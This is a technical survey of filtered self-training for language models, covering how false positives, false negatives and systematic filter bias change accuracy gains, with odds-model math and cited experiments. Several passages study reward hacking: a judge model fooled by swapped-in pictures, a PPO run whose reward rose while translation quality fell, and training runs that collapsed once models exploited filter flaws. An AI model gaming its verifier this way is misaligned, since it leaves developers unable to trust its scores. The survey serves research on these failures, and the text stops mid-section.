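# How noisy or biased answer filters change the gains from self-training

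## How filtered self-training works and how a filter can be wrong

Filtered self-training is a way to improve a language model using its own output. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a filter keeps some of them, and further training (fine-tuning) makes the model more likely to produce answers like those the filter kept. The filter can be anything that separates answers to keep from answers to discard, such as an answer key, unit tests (small checks of whether a program behaves as it should), a majority vote among the model's own answers, a second model acting as judge, or a user who accepts or dismisses suggestions.

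The method is a few years old and still in use. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points to stages of this kind in the training of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. The method's best-known successes are in mathematics and programming, where the filter was close to a clean answer key, but most tasks have no such key. That raises two questions. How many mistakes can a filter make before the gain disappears or turns into a loss? And what kinds of mistake result from filtering on each of the signals developers can collect, such as a completed task or a satisfied user?

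### One round of the loop

The simplest version, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, starts with a model and a few thousand problems. The model writes several answers to each problem, choosing words partly at random so that the answers differ. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) drew 32 answers per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem. The filter then accepts or discards each answer. Because a model solves easy problems far more often than hard ones, easy problems are overrepresented among the accepted answers, so Singh and colleagues kept at most ten answers per problem. Finally, ordinary supervised training on the remaining answers adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each answer, word by word. The new model can then write the answers for another round.

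Training maximises the average of r(x, y) · log p(y | x), where x is a problem, y is an answer, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. The filter sets r(x, y) to 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it, so rejected answers contribute nothing. Singh and colleagues show that the ideal outcome is a model that gives each answer with a probability proportional to r(x, y) · p(y | x), with p taken from the old model. The new model then behaves as the old one did when the filter accepted its answers. The formula includes the filter's verdict but not whether the answer was right, so errors in the verdict affect the new model.

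### Four early versions

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning and a final answer once per question. They kept the attempts whose final answer matched the answer key, without checking the reasoning. For questions the model got wrong, they added the right answer to the prompt as a hint and had the model try again. Successful attempts joined the training set with the hint deleted. Each round restarted from the original model and trained it on the newly collected set, and the rounds continued until accuracy stopped rising. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6%, when the model had only a few worked examples in its prompt, to 72.5%. Without the hints, it reached 68.8%.

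Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They ran a single round on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A model already fine-tuned on human solutions wrote 100 answers per question. The researchers kept answers with a correct final result and correct arithmetic, then removed near-duplicates. They then trained the pretrained model on the human solutions and the accepted answers together. This raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 35.9% with human solutions alone to 41.7%. LLaMA-33B did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). Yuan and colleagues attributed this to a lack of variety in its accepted answers, which contained 2.8 distinct solution paths per question, compared with 5.3 for the smaller model.

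*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) used a much softer filter. Machine translation has no answer key, so ReST scored each translation with a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements of quality. Translations that scored above a threshold joined the human translations in the training set. ReST made several training passes on the same batch of samples, raising the threshold between passes and starting each pass from the previous model. On a German-to-English benchmark, the average reward score rose from 70.9 to 77.8 after one batch and to 83.1 after a second. But the reward model that filtered the translations also produced these scores. Human raters scored every version of ReST above the baseline, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model, and their ratings favoured stopping after one batch.

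Singh and colleagues simplified this scheme into ReST-EM (EM is expectation-maximisation, the statistical procedure behind the formula above). Their filter accepted or rejected each solution, using an answer key for the competition problems in the MATH benchmark and unit tests for the programming problems in APPS. They trained over several rounds, leaving out human solutions and restarting from the base model each time. Google's PaLM 2-L gained 6.34 percentage points on MATH. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds made the model worse, probably because it overfitted to a small set of training problems.

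All of these figures come from models that newer ones have long overtaken, but they are still a useful baseline for what a fairly clean filter can do. Gains stalled for LLaMA-33B and reversed on APPS for reasons that the experimenters did not trace to the filter, so a bad result with a noisy filter means little without a clean-filter run for comparison.

### False positives, false negatives and precision

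A false positive is a wrong answer that the filter accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A false negative is a right answer that the filter rejects, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 300 of them right, and the filter accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
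|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 270 | 140 | 410 |
| Rejected | 30 | 560 | 590 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is 20% and the false-negative rate is 10%. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 270 out of 410, or 65.9%. About a third of the training set is wrong, but the set is more than twice as accurate as the model that generated it. If the model imitated the accepted answers perfectly, as the formula assumes, its accuracy on these problems would rise from 30% to 65.9% in one round. Real training raises accuracy on new problems far less. The ReST-EM training sets for MATH contained only answers that matched the key, but test accuracy rose by only about six points.

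A filter's precision depends on the model's answers as well as on the filter. On a harder set of problems, where 50 of the 1,000 answers are right, the same filter accepts 45 right answers and 190 wrong ones, for a precision of 19.1%. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the acceptance rate for wrong ones. In the worked example that factor is 4.5, which turns odds of 300 to 700 into 270 to 140. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model against two different judge models and found one judge less precise than the other, but they caution that part of the difference may come from the answers each judge had to mark.

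The same arithmetic applies to each problem separately. When a model cannot solve a problem, a perfect filter rejects every attempt, and the problem adds nothing to the training data. A filter with a 20% false-positive rate accepts about two of every ten attempts, so the problem adds only wrong answers to the training data.

A filter is often summarized by its Youden index, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Here the index is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. At zero, the filter accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the accepted set is only as accurate as the unfiltered one. Below zero, filtering makes the set less accurate. Filters with the same index can still produce training sets with very different precision. With the same 1,000 answers, a filter that accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones also has an index of 0.70, and its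 precision is 58.8%. A filter that accepts 70% of the right answers and no wrong ones has the same index and a precision of 100%.

### Partial credit, and errors with a pattern

Some filters return a grade, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes, and the developer has to choose the lowest grade to accept. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, built two programming training sets with different thresholds. When they admitted any program that passed at least half of its tests, 58% of the admitted programs passed all of them. When they required only a quarter, 44% did. If the standard is full correctness, the rest are false positives, though each one passed some of its tests.

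Error rates also don't show which answers the filter gets wrong. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on the answer's content. If a filter accepts each wrong answer with a probability of one in five, the 140 wrong answers in the table are a random sample of the model's wrong answers. A systematic error depends on some other feature of the problem or the answer. For example, the filter may accept wrong answers that are long and confident, or a misprint in the answer key may make it reject every right answer to one problem and accept every answer that matches the misprint. There might again be 140 false positives, but they would share a feature that the model can learn from training on them.

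Zhou and colleagues give a clear example of a systematic error. In a benchmark where models build small video games, a judge model scores the running game, including its art. Replacing plain coloured blocks with ready-made pictures raised the art score to 1.8 times its former value without any change to the game's code, and randomly chosen pictures worked as well as suitable ones. The judge's scores barely varied when it scored the same frame again, so averaging repeated scores, the usual remedy for random error, would not have corrected this error.

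A model can reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues show several examples, including a pattern in which the model states that the answer must have some property and asserts that its choice has it, but never explains why. Their filter accepted such answers because the final answer matched the key (multiple-choice questions are especially open to lucky guesses). Koh and colleagues call these cases "false positives", as do Singh and colleagues, who left out STaR's hints because the hints produced many more of them in early trials. Under the definitions above, these cases are not false positives, because the answer is right and a filter that checks only answers has made no error. Wrong answers that pass the filter and right answers with faulty reasoning need separate names because they need different remedies. A better answer key reduces the number of wrong answers accepted,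 but it does not help remove faulty reasoning that leads to a right answer.

Programs are slightly different. Code that passes its tests but fails on an untested input is wrong, so it counts as a false positive in the strict sense.

### What happens to a rejected answer

In the loop described so far, the filter determines which answers enter the training set. A false positive adds a wrong answer, and a false negative leaves out a right one. Leaving out a right answer does little harm if the model has written other right answers to the same problem, but a good deal if it was the only one. The model isn't trained on rejected answers, so they become less likely only to the extent that the accepted answers become more likely.

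Online reinforcement learning instead uses the filter's verdict as a reward, with the model writing fresh answers at every step and being updated at once. Common methods also compare each reward with an average, which in GRPO, a widely used method, is taken over the answers to the same problem. Suppose the model writes eight answers, four of them right, and the filter wrongly rejects one of the four. If accepted answers earn 1 and rejected answers earn 0, the average reward is 3/8. Training then makes the three accepted answers more likely and the other five less likely, including the right answer that the filter misjudged. Zhou and colleagues likewise note that a false negative in this setting penalises a correct answer. Error rates that are tolerable in one kind of training may therefore be harmful in the other, so results do not carry over without a test.

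Fresh sampling also gives the model more chances to find and exploit a systematic error. Gulcehre and colleagues may have seen this when they compared ReST with PPO, an online method, on a similar amount of data. The online model's reward score rose only from 70.9 to 71.6, while its BLEU score, an older measure of word overlap with a human translation, fell by nearly 8 points. ReST's BLEU score did not change. This is a single comparison from 2023, and Gulcehre and colleagues say only that the drop "indicates a potential reward hacking behaviour".

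### Whose answers the model learns from

The same filter can also sort answers from a stronger model. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes rejection sampling as a frequent choice for mathematical fine-tuning, and in its version a teacher model supplies the answers. This often works better than self-training. Singh and colleagues found that the small PaLM 2 model learned more from the large model's accepted answers than from its own. Yuan and colleagues pooled accepted answers from several models and raised LLaMA-7B to 49.3% on GSM8K, instead of 41.7%.

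When studying filter errors, it matters a lot whether the answers come from the model itself or from a teacher. If the model in the worked example trained on its own answers with no filter, 30% of the training set would be right, the same as the model's own accuracy, so there would be no obvious reason for its accuracy to improve. If a teacher that is right 80% of the time wrote the answers, 80% of the unfiltered set would be right, and the student could learn a lot from it even with a useless filter. An experiment with a teacher's answers can therefore make a noisy filter look harmless, because the gains come from the quality of the teacher's answers.

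## What mathematical models predict about the break-even point

If each new model reproduces the accepted answers perfectly, the arithmetic of the worked example extends to any number of rounds. Each round gives

new odds of a right answer = old odds × (s / f)

where s is the share of right answers that the filter accepts, f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

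The filter from the worked example has a factor of 4.5. With that filter, a model that starts at 30% accuracy reaches 65.9% after one round, 89.7% after two and 97.5% after three. This assumes that the filter's errors are random, so it still accepts one in five wrong answers in each round.

The break-even point is a Youden index of zero, where the filter accepts right answers (s) and wrong answers (f) at the same rate. Below this point, accuracy falls. If a filter accepts 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, accuracy drops from 30% to 26.3% after one round and 22.9% after two. Any filter above break-even produces a gain. A filter that accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones adds only 2.5 points to the same 30% starting accuracy in the first round, but twenty rounds would raise it to 82%. If real filters made only random errors and real training copied the accepted answers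 perfectly, almost any filter above break-even could produce high accuracy given enough rounds.

### Errors with a pattern

The prediction changes when the filter's errors follow a pattern. Suppose the same model gives 30 right answers in every 100, and 10 of the 70 wrong answers share a feature that the filter never penalises, such as a confident tone. The filter always accepts those 10 and always rejects the other 60. It still accepts 90% of right answers, at random. Its false-positive rate is 10 out of 70, or 14%, so by this measure it is better than the filter with random errors.

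In the first round, the filter accepts 27 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and accuracy rises to 73.0%. But all of the new model's wrong answers are of the kind the filter always accepts, so the false-positive rate rises from 14% to 100% and the Youden index falls from 0.76 to −0.10. Each later round keeps all of the wrong answers and nine-tenths of the right ones.

| | Random errors: accuracy | Random errors: share accepted | Patterned errors: accuracy | Patterned errors: share accepted |
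|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 37.0% |
| Round 1 | 65.9% | 66.1% | 73.0% | 92.7% |
| Round 2 | 89.7% | 82.8% | 70.8% | 92.9% |
| Round 3 | 97.5% | 88.3% | 68.6% | 93.1% |

With patterned errors, accuracy drops below 50% in round 11 and below its starting point in round 19. The share of answers that the filter accepts rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the model was steadily improving. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports the same divergence in reinforcement learning. When the initial share of wrong-but-accepted answers was 0.5, acceptance rose while correctness fell from the start. When it was 0.1, both rose throughout the measured period.

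The decline also depends on the false negatives. If the filter accepted every right answer, the mix of right to wrong answers would stay at 30 to 10 after the first round, and accuracy would hold at 75%. If the rejected tenth of right answers all shared one unusual format, the model would lose that format after one round, the filter would accept everything else it wrote, and accuracy would hold at 73.0%. Two filters can therefore both start by accepting 14% of wrong answers and rejecting 10% of right ones, yet one can lead to a stable gain and the other to a slow collapse.

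In general, the type of answer that the filter accepts most often takes over, whether or not it is right. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) similarly describes self-training as selection that removes the errors a verifier can detect and keeps the ones it can't. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal version, in which a user sees several outputs and picks one, favouring outputs with a higher reward r (a number for how much people like them). As the number of outputs on offer grows, the effect of a round of retraining approaches multiplying each output's probability by e^r and dividing by the average of e^r. This is the odds model with e^r in place of the acceptance rate. Over repeated rounds, the model converges to producing only the highest-reward outputs that the first model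 could produce, in their original proportions.

A flaw in the filter therefore does no damage if the model never produces answers that exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of filter errors in reinforcement learning, makes the same point. Some of the training runs it covers collapsed after the model began producing such answers.

### Copying, human data and generalisation

Real training does not copy perfectly, so the odds model predicts the direction of change better than its size. Singh and colleagues, for example, got a gain of only six points from a clean answer key.

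It also leaves out human data, which many developers keep in the training set. In the patterned example, if correct human answers to the same problems make up a fixed share of more than 10% of the training set in every round, they outweigh the correct answers that the filter wrongly rejects, and the wrong answers disappear. With a share of 5%, accuracy settles at 50%. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that mixing in real data at every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the distribution that best fits the real data, while the average reward still rises above its starting level. But the reward is only as reliable as the people or the filter behind it. A developer who has correct human answers to the same problems also already has an answer key, so this remedy is hardest to apply to tasks without one, which need it most.

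Finally, the odds model treats each problem separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. A sound method learned on problems where the filter is reliable can therefore spread to problems where it isn't, but a trick that passes the filter can also spread from one problem to another.

### Hard problems and large sampling budgets

On the harder problems in the worked example, one round of self-training raises the model's accuracy from 5% to only 19%, so a developer who stops there has trained it mostly on wrong answers. Two more rounds would raise accuracy to 51.6% and then 82.7%, so in theory hard problems just need more rounds.

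Variation in difficulty also lowers the overall gain. If half of the problems start at 55% accuracy and half at 5%, the average is 30%, as before. One round raises the easier half to 84.6% and the harder half to 19.1%, for an average of 51.9% instead of 65.9%.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, write the share of accepted answers that are wrong as

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

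where α is the model's accuracy on a problem and ε is the false-positive rate. This is one minus the precision of a filter that accepts every right answer. They use it to argue that writing many answers per problem has a hidden cost. For any one problem, the formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts. More attempts do bring in problems that had no accepted answer before, and those are mostly problems that the model can barely solve.

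If the filter first accepts an answer at attempt N, a simple estimate of the acceptance rate on that problem is 1/N. With a false-positive rate of 20%, the formula gives a wrong share of 25% when N is 2, 50% when N is 3 and 75% when N is 4. From N = 5 onward it is 100%, because the estimated acceptance rate is no higher than the 20% expected from a model that never solves the problem. One acceptance is weak evidence for a rate, so Rao and colleagues repeat the argument with a probability distribution over α. The expected wrong share still rises with N.

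Human experts also re-marked a sample of accepted answers. They judged 28% to be false positives on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. This trend fits the argument, but the percentages themselves are harder to interpret because the paper elsewhere counts right answers with broken reasoning as spurious, and the experts may have done so here.

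Whether this makes large budgets a bad idea is less clear. When Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the answers in the key with "0", the model matched a corrupted answer in 28.1% of samples with 16 attempts per problem, and in 4.3% with two. Yet after four rounds, the model with 16 attempts scored 19.1% and the model with two scored 12.7%. The larger budget also supplied about four times as many training examples. (The training method, DPO, learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers, so the result may not carry over exactly to training on accepted answers alone.)

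### An equation for reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning needs a different model because it makes rejected answers less likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive one for GRPO. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly. If the filter's errors are random, right answers earn a higher average reward than wrong ones, and the difference is exactly the Youden index J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ within the group of answers, so the gap becomes J/σ. Working out how this gap moves the model's probabilities gives

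dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

where t is training time and η is the learning rate. The factor p²(1 − p)² makes change slow when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong, and a model that never solves a problem learns nothing from it.

Everything on the right apart from J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J determines whether accuracy rises or falls. When J is above zero, wrong answers disappear and accuracy rises towards 100%. When J is zero, accuracy does not change systematically. When J is below zero, accuracy falls towards zero. Random errors therefore affect how fast the model learns but not the accuracy it approaches, which the paper describes as "rate, not fate". The paper estimates that training with a filter whose index is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

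The GRPO equation has the same break-even point as the odds model, but errors have a different effect above it. A strict filter that accepts 30% of right answers and no wrong ones has the same index, 0.3, as a lax filter that accepts every right answer and 70% of wrong ones. For a model at 12.8% accuracy, the odds model predicts a rise to 100% in one round with the strict filter and to 17.3% with the lax one. In the GRPO equation, the two filters differ only through σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, and learning starts about 2.3 times as fast with the strict one. False positives should therefore do relatively more damage when a developer fine-tunes on accepted answers than when the same filter supplies rewards.

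Rad and colleagues tested the equation on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that started at about 12.8% accuracy. They trained it on 10,239 problems, with eight answers per problem at each step, and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. The table gives accuracy on 594 held-out problems after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| Youden index | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy | Change (points) |
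|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The filter with an index of 0.7, which has the same error rates as the one in the worked example, kept almost three-quarters of the clean gain. Gains shrank as the index fell and nearly vanished at zero, as the equation predicts.

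At an index of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to how quickly the last errors disappear late in training, but under their formulas those errors disappear faster with the filter that has no false negatives, and that filter did worse. The σ term is a better explanation. When most answers are wrong, a lax filter rewards many wrong answers, which raises σ and shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers. By the equation, learning is faster with the strict filter below 50% accuracy and with the lax one above it, and the model being trained stayed well below 50%.

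The collapse at an index of −0.1 is larger than the equation predicts. An index that close to zero should change accuracy more slowly than an index of 0.3, but the model lost nearly all of its ability in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer answers, which the software cuts off and scores as zero, adding unintended false negatives. The runs were also too short to show whether a model with a noisy filter eventually catches up, so the experiment supports the claim about the direction of change but does not settle the claim about final accuracy.

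The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that J stays positive. The equation allows J to change, but the experiment held the error rates fixed and made every error at random. In the patterned example above, J fell from 0.76 before training to −0.10 after one round, so a single measurement at the start would have missed the drop below zero. Many developers penalize a model for drifting away from the original, but this experiment switched that penalty off. According to the theory, a model trained with the penalty settles somewhere between its starting point and the extreme, even when J is negative.

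### When a majority of right labels is enough

A model that generalises can end up more accurate than its training data. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, prove this for a simple case in which every example belongs to one of two classes. A generator labels the examples and gets a share p of them wrong. A filter then keeps a share φ of the correctly labelled examples and a share ψ of the wrongly labelled ones, and a linear classifier trains on what remains. With unlimited data, the classifier matches the best possible one if p is below

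p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and gets every example wrong if p is above it. Rearranging the formula shows that the condition is simply that more than half of the kept labels are right. The classifier has to fit one rule to all of the examples, so the minority of wrong labels cancels out. A training set that is 60% right gives 60% accuracy in the odds model and 100% here.

For the filter in the worked example, the break-even error rate p* is 0.82. A generator that is wrong 70% of the time is below this threshold, but one that is wrong 95% of the time is above it. With no filter, p* is 0.5.

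The change around the break-even point is much more gradual when data is limited and the task is harder. Feng and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices, and its predictions were within 1% of the true values about 20% of the time. They kept every prediction that met this standard and a chosen share of those that didn't, then trained new transformers from scratch on the filtered data. Without filtering, the new models did worse than the original even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the original had. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled.

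The new models matched the generator at a p* of about 0.65, which means that the filter could accept about 54% of wrong predictions before the gain vanished. At that point only about a third of the training set was right. The theorem puts the threshold at the generator's error rate, which was 0.80. Feng and colleagues regard the two figures as close, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation. Near misses probably explain part of it, since two-thirds of the generator's predictions were within 2% of the truth and many "wrong" examples were therefore nearly right.

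In their test on news summaries, the stronger model was the worse filter. A fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the Llama-2 generator, but training on the Llama-2 summaries it selected worked about as well as training on a random selection. Training on the summaries Llama-2 selected from its own output worked better. The value of p*, measured on the summaries, predicted this ordering.

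The theorem assumes two classes, but an open-ended problem given to a language model has many possible wrong answers. If these are scattered, the model could learn the right answer even when it makes up much less than half of the training set, but a fairly small number of matching wrong answers could outweigh it. The theorem also covers only one round of training, so it doesn't predict what happens when the same filter is applied to the new model's errors.

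### A biased filter over many rounds

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the loop over many rounds with a filter that is consistently biased in one direction. The task is linear regression, which means estimating a set of coefficients, θ*, from noisy data. The filter has its own coefficients, θc, and accepts a generated data point if it lies close enough to the value θc predicts. The filter's bias is the distance between θc and θ*. In each round, the current model generates data, the filter discards the points too far from its predictions, and a new model fits the rest.

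After one round of filtered self-training, the model's expected squared error has three parts: sampling noise, which shrinks as the accepted set grows; variance left over from the first model, which learned from limited real data; and bias added by the filter. Filtering reduces the leftover variance by discarding generated points that reflect the first model's worst mistakes. The round produces a gain if this reduction is larger than the bias and sampling noise the round adds, so a mediocre filter helps most when the starting model is poor. In simulations with 100 real and 800 synthetic data points, the retrained model did better than the original when the bias was small and worse when it was large.

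Over many rounds, the model converges on θc, the filter's coefficients. Its expected squared distance from θc shrinks by a constant factor per round, apart from sampling noise that fades if the accepted sets keep growing. A stricter filter speeds up convergence but does not change the endpoint. Self-training therefore leaves the model better than it started only if θc is closer to the truth than the first model's coefficients were. An unbiased filter gives lasting improvement, while a strongly biased one makes the model worse. With a mild bias, accuracy rises for a while and then levels off or declines, much as in the patterned example.

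Feng and colleagues were surprised to find in their simulations that, with a somewhat inaccurate filter, about 10,000 selected examples gave better results than a larger number. A possible explanation is that more data averages out random noise but doesn't remove the filter's bias.

Yi and colleagues checked the pattern on handwritten digits, starting with an image generator trained on only 500 real images. With a filter trained on 60,000 real images, the generator improved greatly at first and then plateaued. Its final error score was 21.17 (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 images. With filters trained on fewer images, the generator plateaued earlier or got worse. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved and then levelled off over 15 rounds, but its filter scored each summary against a human-written one, so the test provides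 little evidence about biased filters.

The theory assumes one true set of coefficients, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no equivalent. Many filters for language models also have no single centre to pull the model towards. Unit tests, for example, accept correct programs of very different designs and some incorrect ones. If they accept all of these equally often, the result of Ferbach and colleagues applies instead, and the final mix depends on how common each kind of program was before training.

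## Experiments that inject errors into the filter

The mathematical models give different predictions for how quickly the gain from self-training shrinks as the filter gets worse. Feng and colleagues predict a sharp threshold, while Yi and colleagues predict that the result of a single round changes smoothly with the filter's bias. These predictions are hard to test on a real language model because a worse filter usually changes several things at once. With a more lenient filter, the language model trains on more data and a different mix of problems, as well as more mistakes.

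Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used count-matched comparisons, in which every filter supplies the same number of training examples. In their main experiments, they also fixed the mix of problems, set the share of wrong answers, and repeated the training 8 to 23 times with different random seeds to distinguish small effects from chance.

### Training sets with a chosen share of wrong answers

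Zhou and colleagues started with a version of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, that they had briefly fine-tuned on 300 solutions to introductory programming problems from APPS. On 470 problems kept out of training, its pass@1 was 20.4%. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is right, here meaning that the program passes all its unit tests.

The model then wrote programs for a separate set of training problems, and the researchers used these to build training sets of 1,300 programs each. In the cleanest set, every program passed all of its tests. In the other sets, they replaced some passing programs with failing ones that the model had written for problems already in the set. The original solutions stayed in the training data throughout.

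| Precision of the training set | Gain in pass@1 (points) | Gain if proportional to precision | Wrong answers accepted (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 | 0% |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.46 | 4% |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 | 9% |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 | 26% |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 | 77% |

The gain was very nearly proportional to precision, and chance could explain each small departure from a straight line. Zhou and colleagues first analysed 150 of the test problems and added the other 320 only after settling on their method. The results on those 320 alone were almost the same, with gains from 7.77 points down to 2.05.

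The last column is a rough conversion into false-positive rates, assuming the filter accepts every right answer and the model is right 20.4% of the time. Such a filter would lose about a quarter of the gain by accepting 9% of wrong answers and about half by accepting 26%. Raising the rate from 26% to 77% would remove only another quarter. Increases in the false-positive rate do the most harm when the rate is low because this model writes about four wrong programs for every right one, so even a low rate lets in many wrong programs.

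The break-even point may also be lower than the odds model predicts. According to the odds model, training helps only if the accepted answers are more accurate than the language model's unfiltered answers. In a related experiment with eight attempts per problem, the language model solved 527 of 1,500 training problems at least once and supplied 1,300 passing programs, so at least 31% of its attempts at those 527 problems were right. If the problems in the table were similar, the set with 25% precision was less accurate than an unfiltered set would have been, yet training on it still produced a gain of almost two points. One possible reason is that right programs for a problem have more in common than wrong ones, so the model learns more from them. This would fit Feng and colleagues' finding that a model can end up more accurate than its training data.

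### Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers

To compare the two kinds of error, Zhou and colleagues drew 48 programs per problem and built six training sets of 944 programs, each with the same number of programs for each problem. One set was clean. In another, they replaced a quarter of the programs with failing ones. For three more, they hid a quarter, half or three quarters of the passing programs for every problem and filled the set from the rest. The sixth set had a 25% error rate, split equally between the two kinds of error.

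Hiding three quarters of the right answers lowered pass@1 by 0.03 points compared with the clean set (95% confidence interval from a 0.74-point loss to a 0.63-point gain). Hiding fewer made no measurable difference either. Replacing a quarter of the set with wrong answers lowered pass@1 by 1.58 points (0.95 to 2.23). The mixed set lowered it by 0.87 points, close to the 0.79 expected from its wrong answers alone.

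The odds model predicts this asymmetry, because a filter that accepts no wrong answers has 100% precision no matter how many right answers it rejects. But false negatives still make sampling less efficient, since collecting the same number of right answers takes about four times as many samples if the filter rejects three quarters of them.

A training set with more wrong answers also has fewer right ones, so the loss might have come from the missing right answers. Zhou and colleagues checked this with another set of training runs, again with eight seeds.

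| Training set | Change in pass@1 compared with 944 different right answers (points) |
|---|---|
| 708 right answers, with copies to bring the total to 944 | +0.40 |
| 708 right answers only | −0.91 |
| 708 right answers and 236 wrong ones | −2.17 |

Only the loss in the last row is clearly larger than chance would produce. The model trained with wrong answers scored 2.57 points lower than the one trained with copies of right answers in their place. It also scored 1.27 points lower than the one trained with those places left empty, even though that model had a quarter fewer training steps. Wrong answers therefore do harm beyond taking the place of right ones.

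The straight line in the first table probably combines two effects: diminishing returns from right answers and harm from wrong ones. If each right answer added a fixed amount and wrong answers added nothing, removing a quarter of the right answers would have cut the gain by a quarter, but it had little effect. The two effects happened to add up to a straight line here, but they may not for another model or task.

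### Strict, partial and lenient filters

Developers usually choose a filter rule and must accept its precision. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared three rules on the eight programs the model wrote for each of 1,500 problems. The strict filter accepted programs that passed every test. The partial filter accepted programs that passed at least half of their tests but not all, and the lenient filter accepted any program with valid syntax that failed at least one test. Each filter supplied 1,300 programs. The table gives averages over eight training seeds. Coverage here is the share of problems the model solves at least once in eight attempts.

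| Model | Pass@1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 20.4% | 41.5% |
| Strict filter | 25.5% | 44.8% |
| Partial filter | 22.5% | 41.0% |
| Lenient filter | 20.3% | 38.3% |

The lenient filter left pass@1 flat but cut coverage, the share of problems solved within eight attempts, by 3.16 points. The model gave correct answers about as often as before, but they were concentrated on fewer problems. A developer who tracked only pass@1 would miss the harm done by the bad training data.

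None of the programs accepted by the partial filter was fully correct, but training on them still raised pass@1 by 2.11 points. Treating all failed programs as equally wrong therefore overstates the damage from near misses. The strict filter did better, and its advantage was about the same (3.3 points) when the researchers used only the 173 training problems for which all three filters had accepted at least one program.

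When the partial filter also accepted programs that passed every test, as a more realistic version would, the strict filter's lead shrank to 0.98 points. The strict filter had gained 5.15 points, so the partial filter seems to have kept about four-fifths of that gain, although only 58% of the programs it accepted were fully correct. Zhou and colleagues place this result on their straight line, but the line is based on the constructed clean set, which gained 7.39 points. Compared with the strict filter a developer would use, the partial filter appears to lose less of the gain than its precision suggests. It may have made up some of the loss by accepting programs for problems where nothing passed every test. Zhou and colleagues also cite an experiment with model-written tests in which relaxing the threshold helped.

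### Larger sampling budgets

Drawing more answers did not compensate for a poor filter in an experiment by Zhou and colleagues. They drew either 8 or 32 programs per problem, applied either the strict or the partial filter, and trained on 900 programs in every case. Drawing 32 programs instead of 8 raised pass@1 by 1.62 points with the strict filter. With the partial filter, it raised pass@1 by 0.31 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The strict filter with 8 programs per problem also beat the partial filter with 32, by 1.78 points.

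On problems the model rarely solves, extra attempts add new correct answers under a strict filter and more near misses under a partial one. However, the partial filter in this comparison accepted no fully correct programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether extra attempts would help with a filter that was, say, 90% precise.

### How far the programming results reach

Within the range Zhou and colleagues tested, the gain shrank towards zero as precision fell, and pass@1 never dropped measurably below its starting level. Several features of the design made such a drop less likely.

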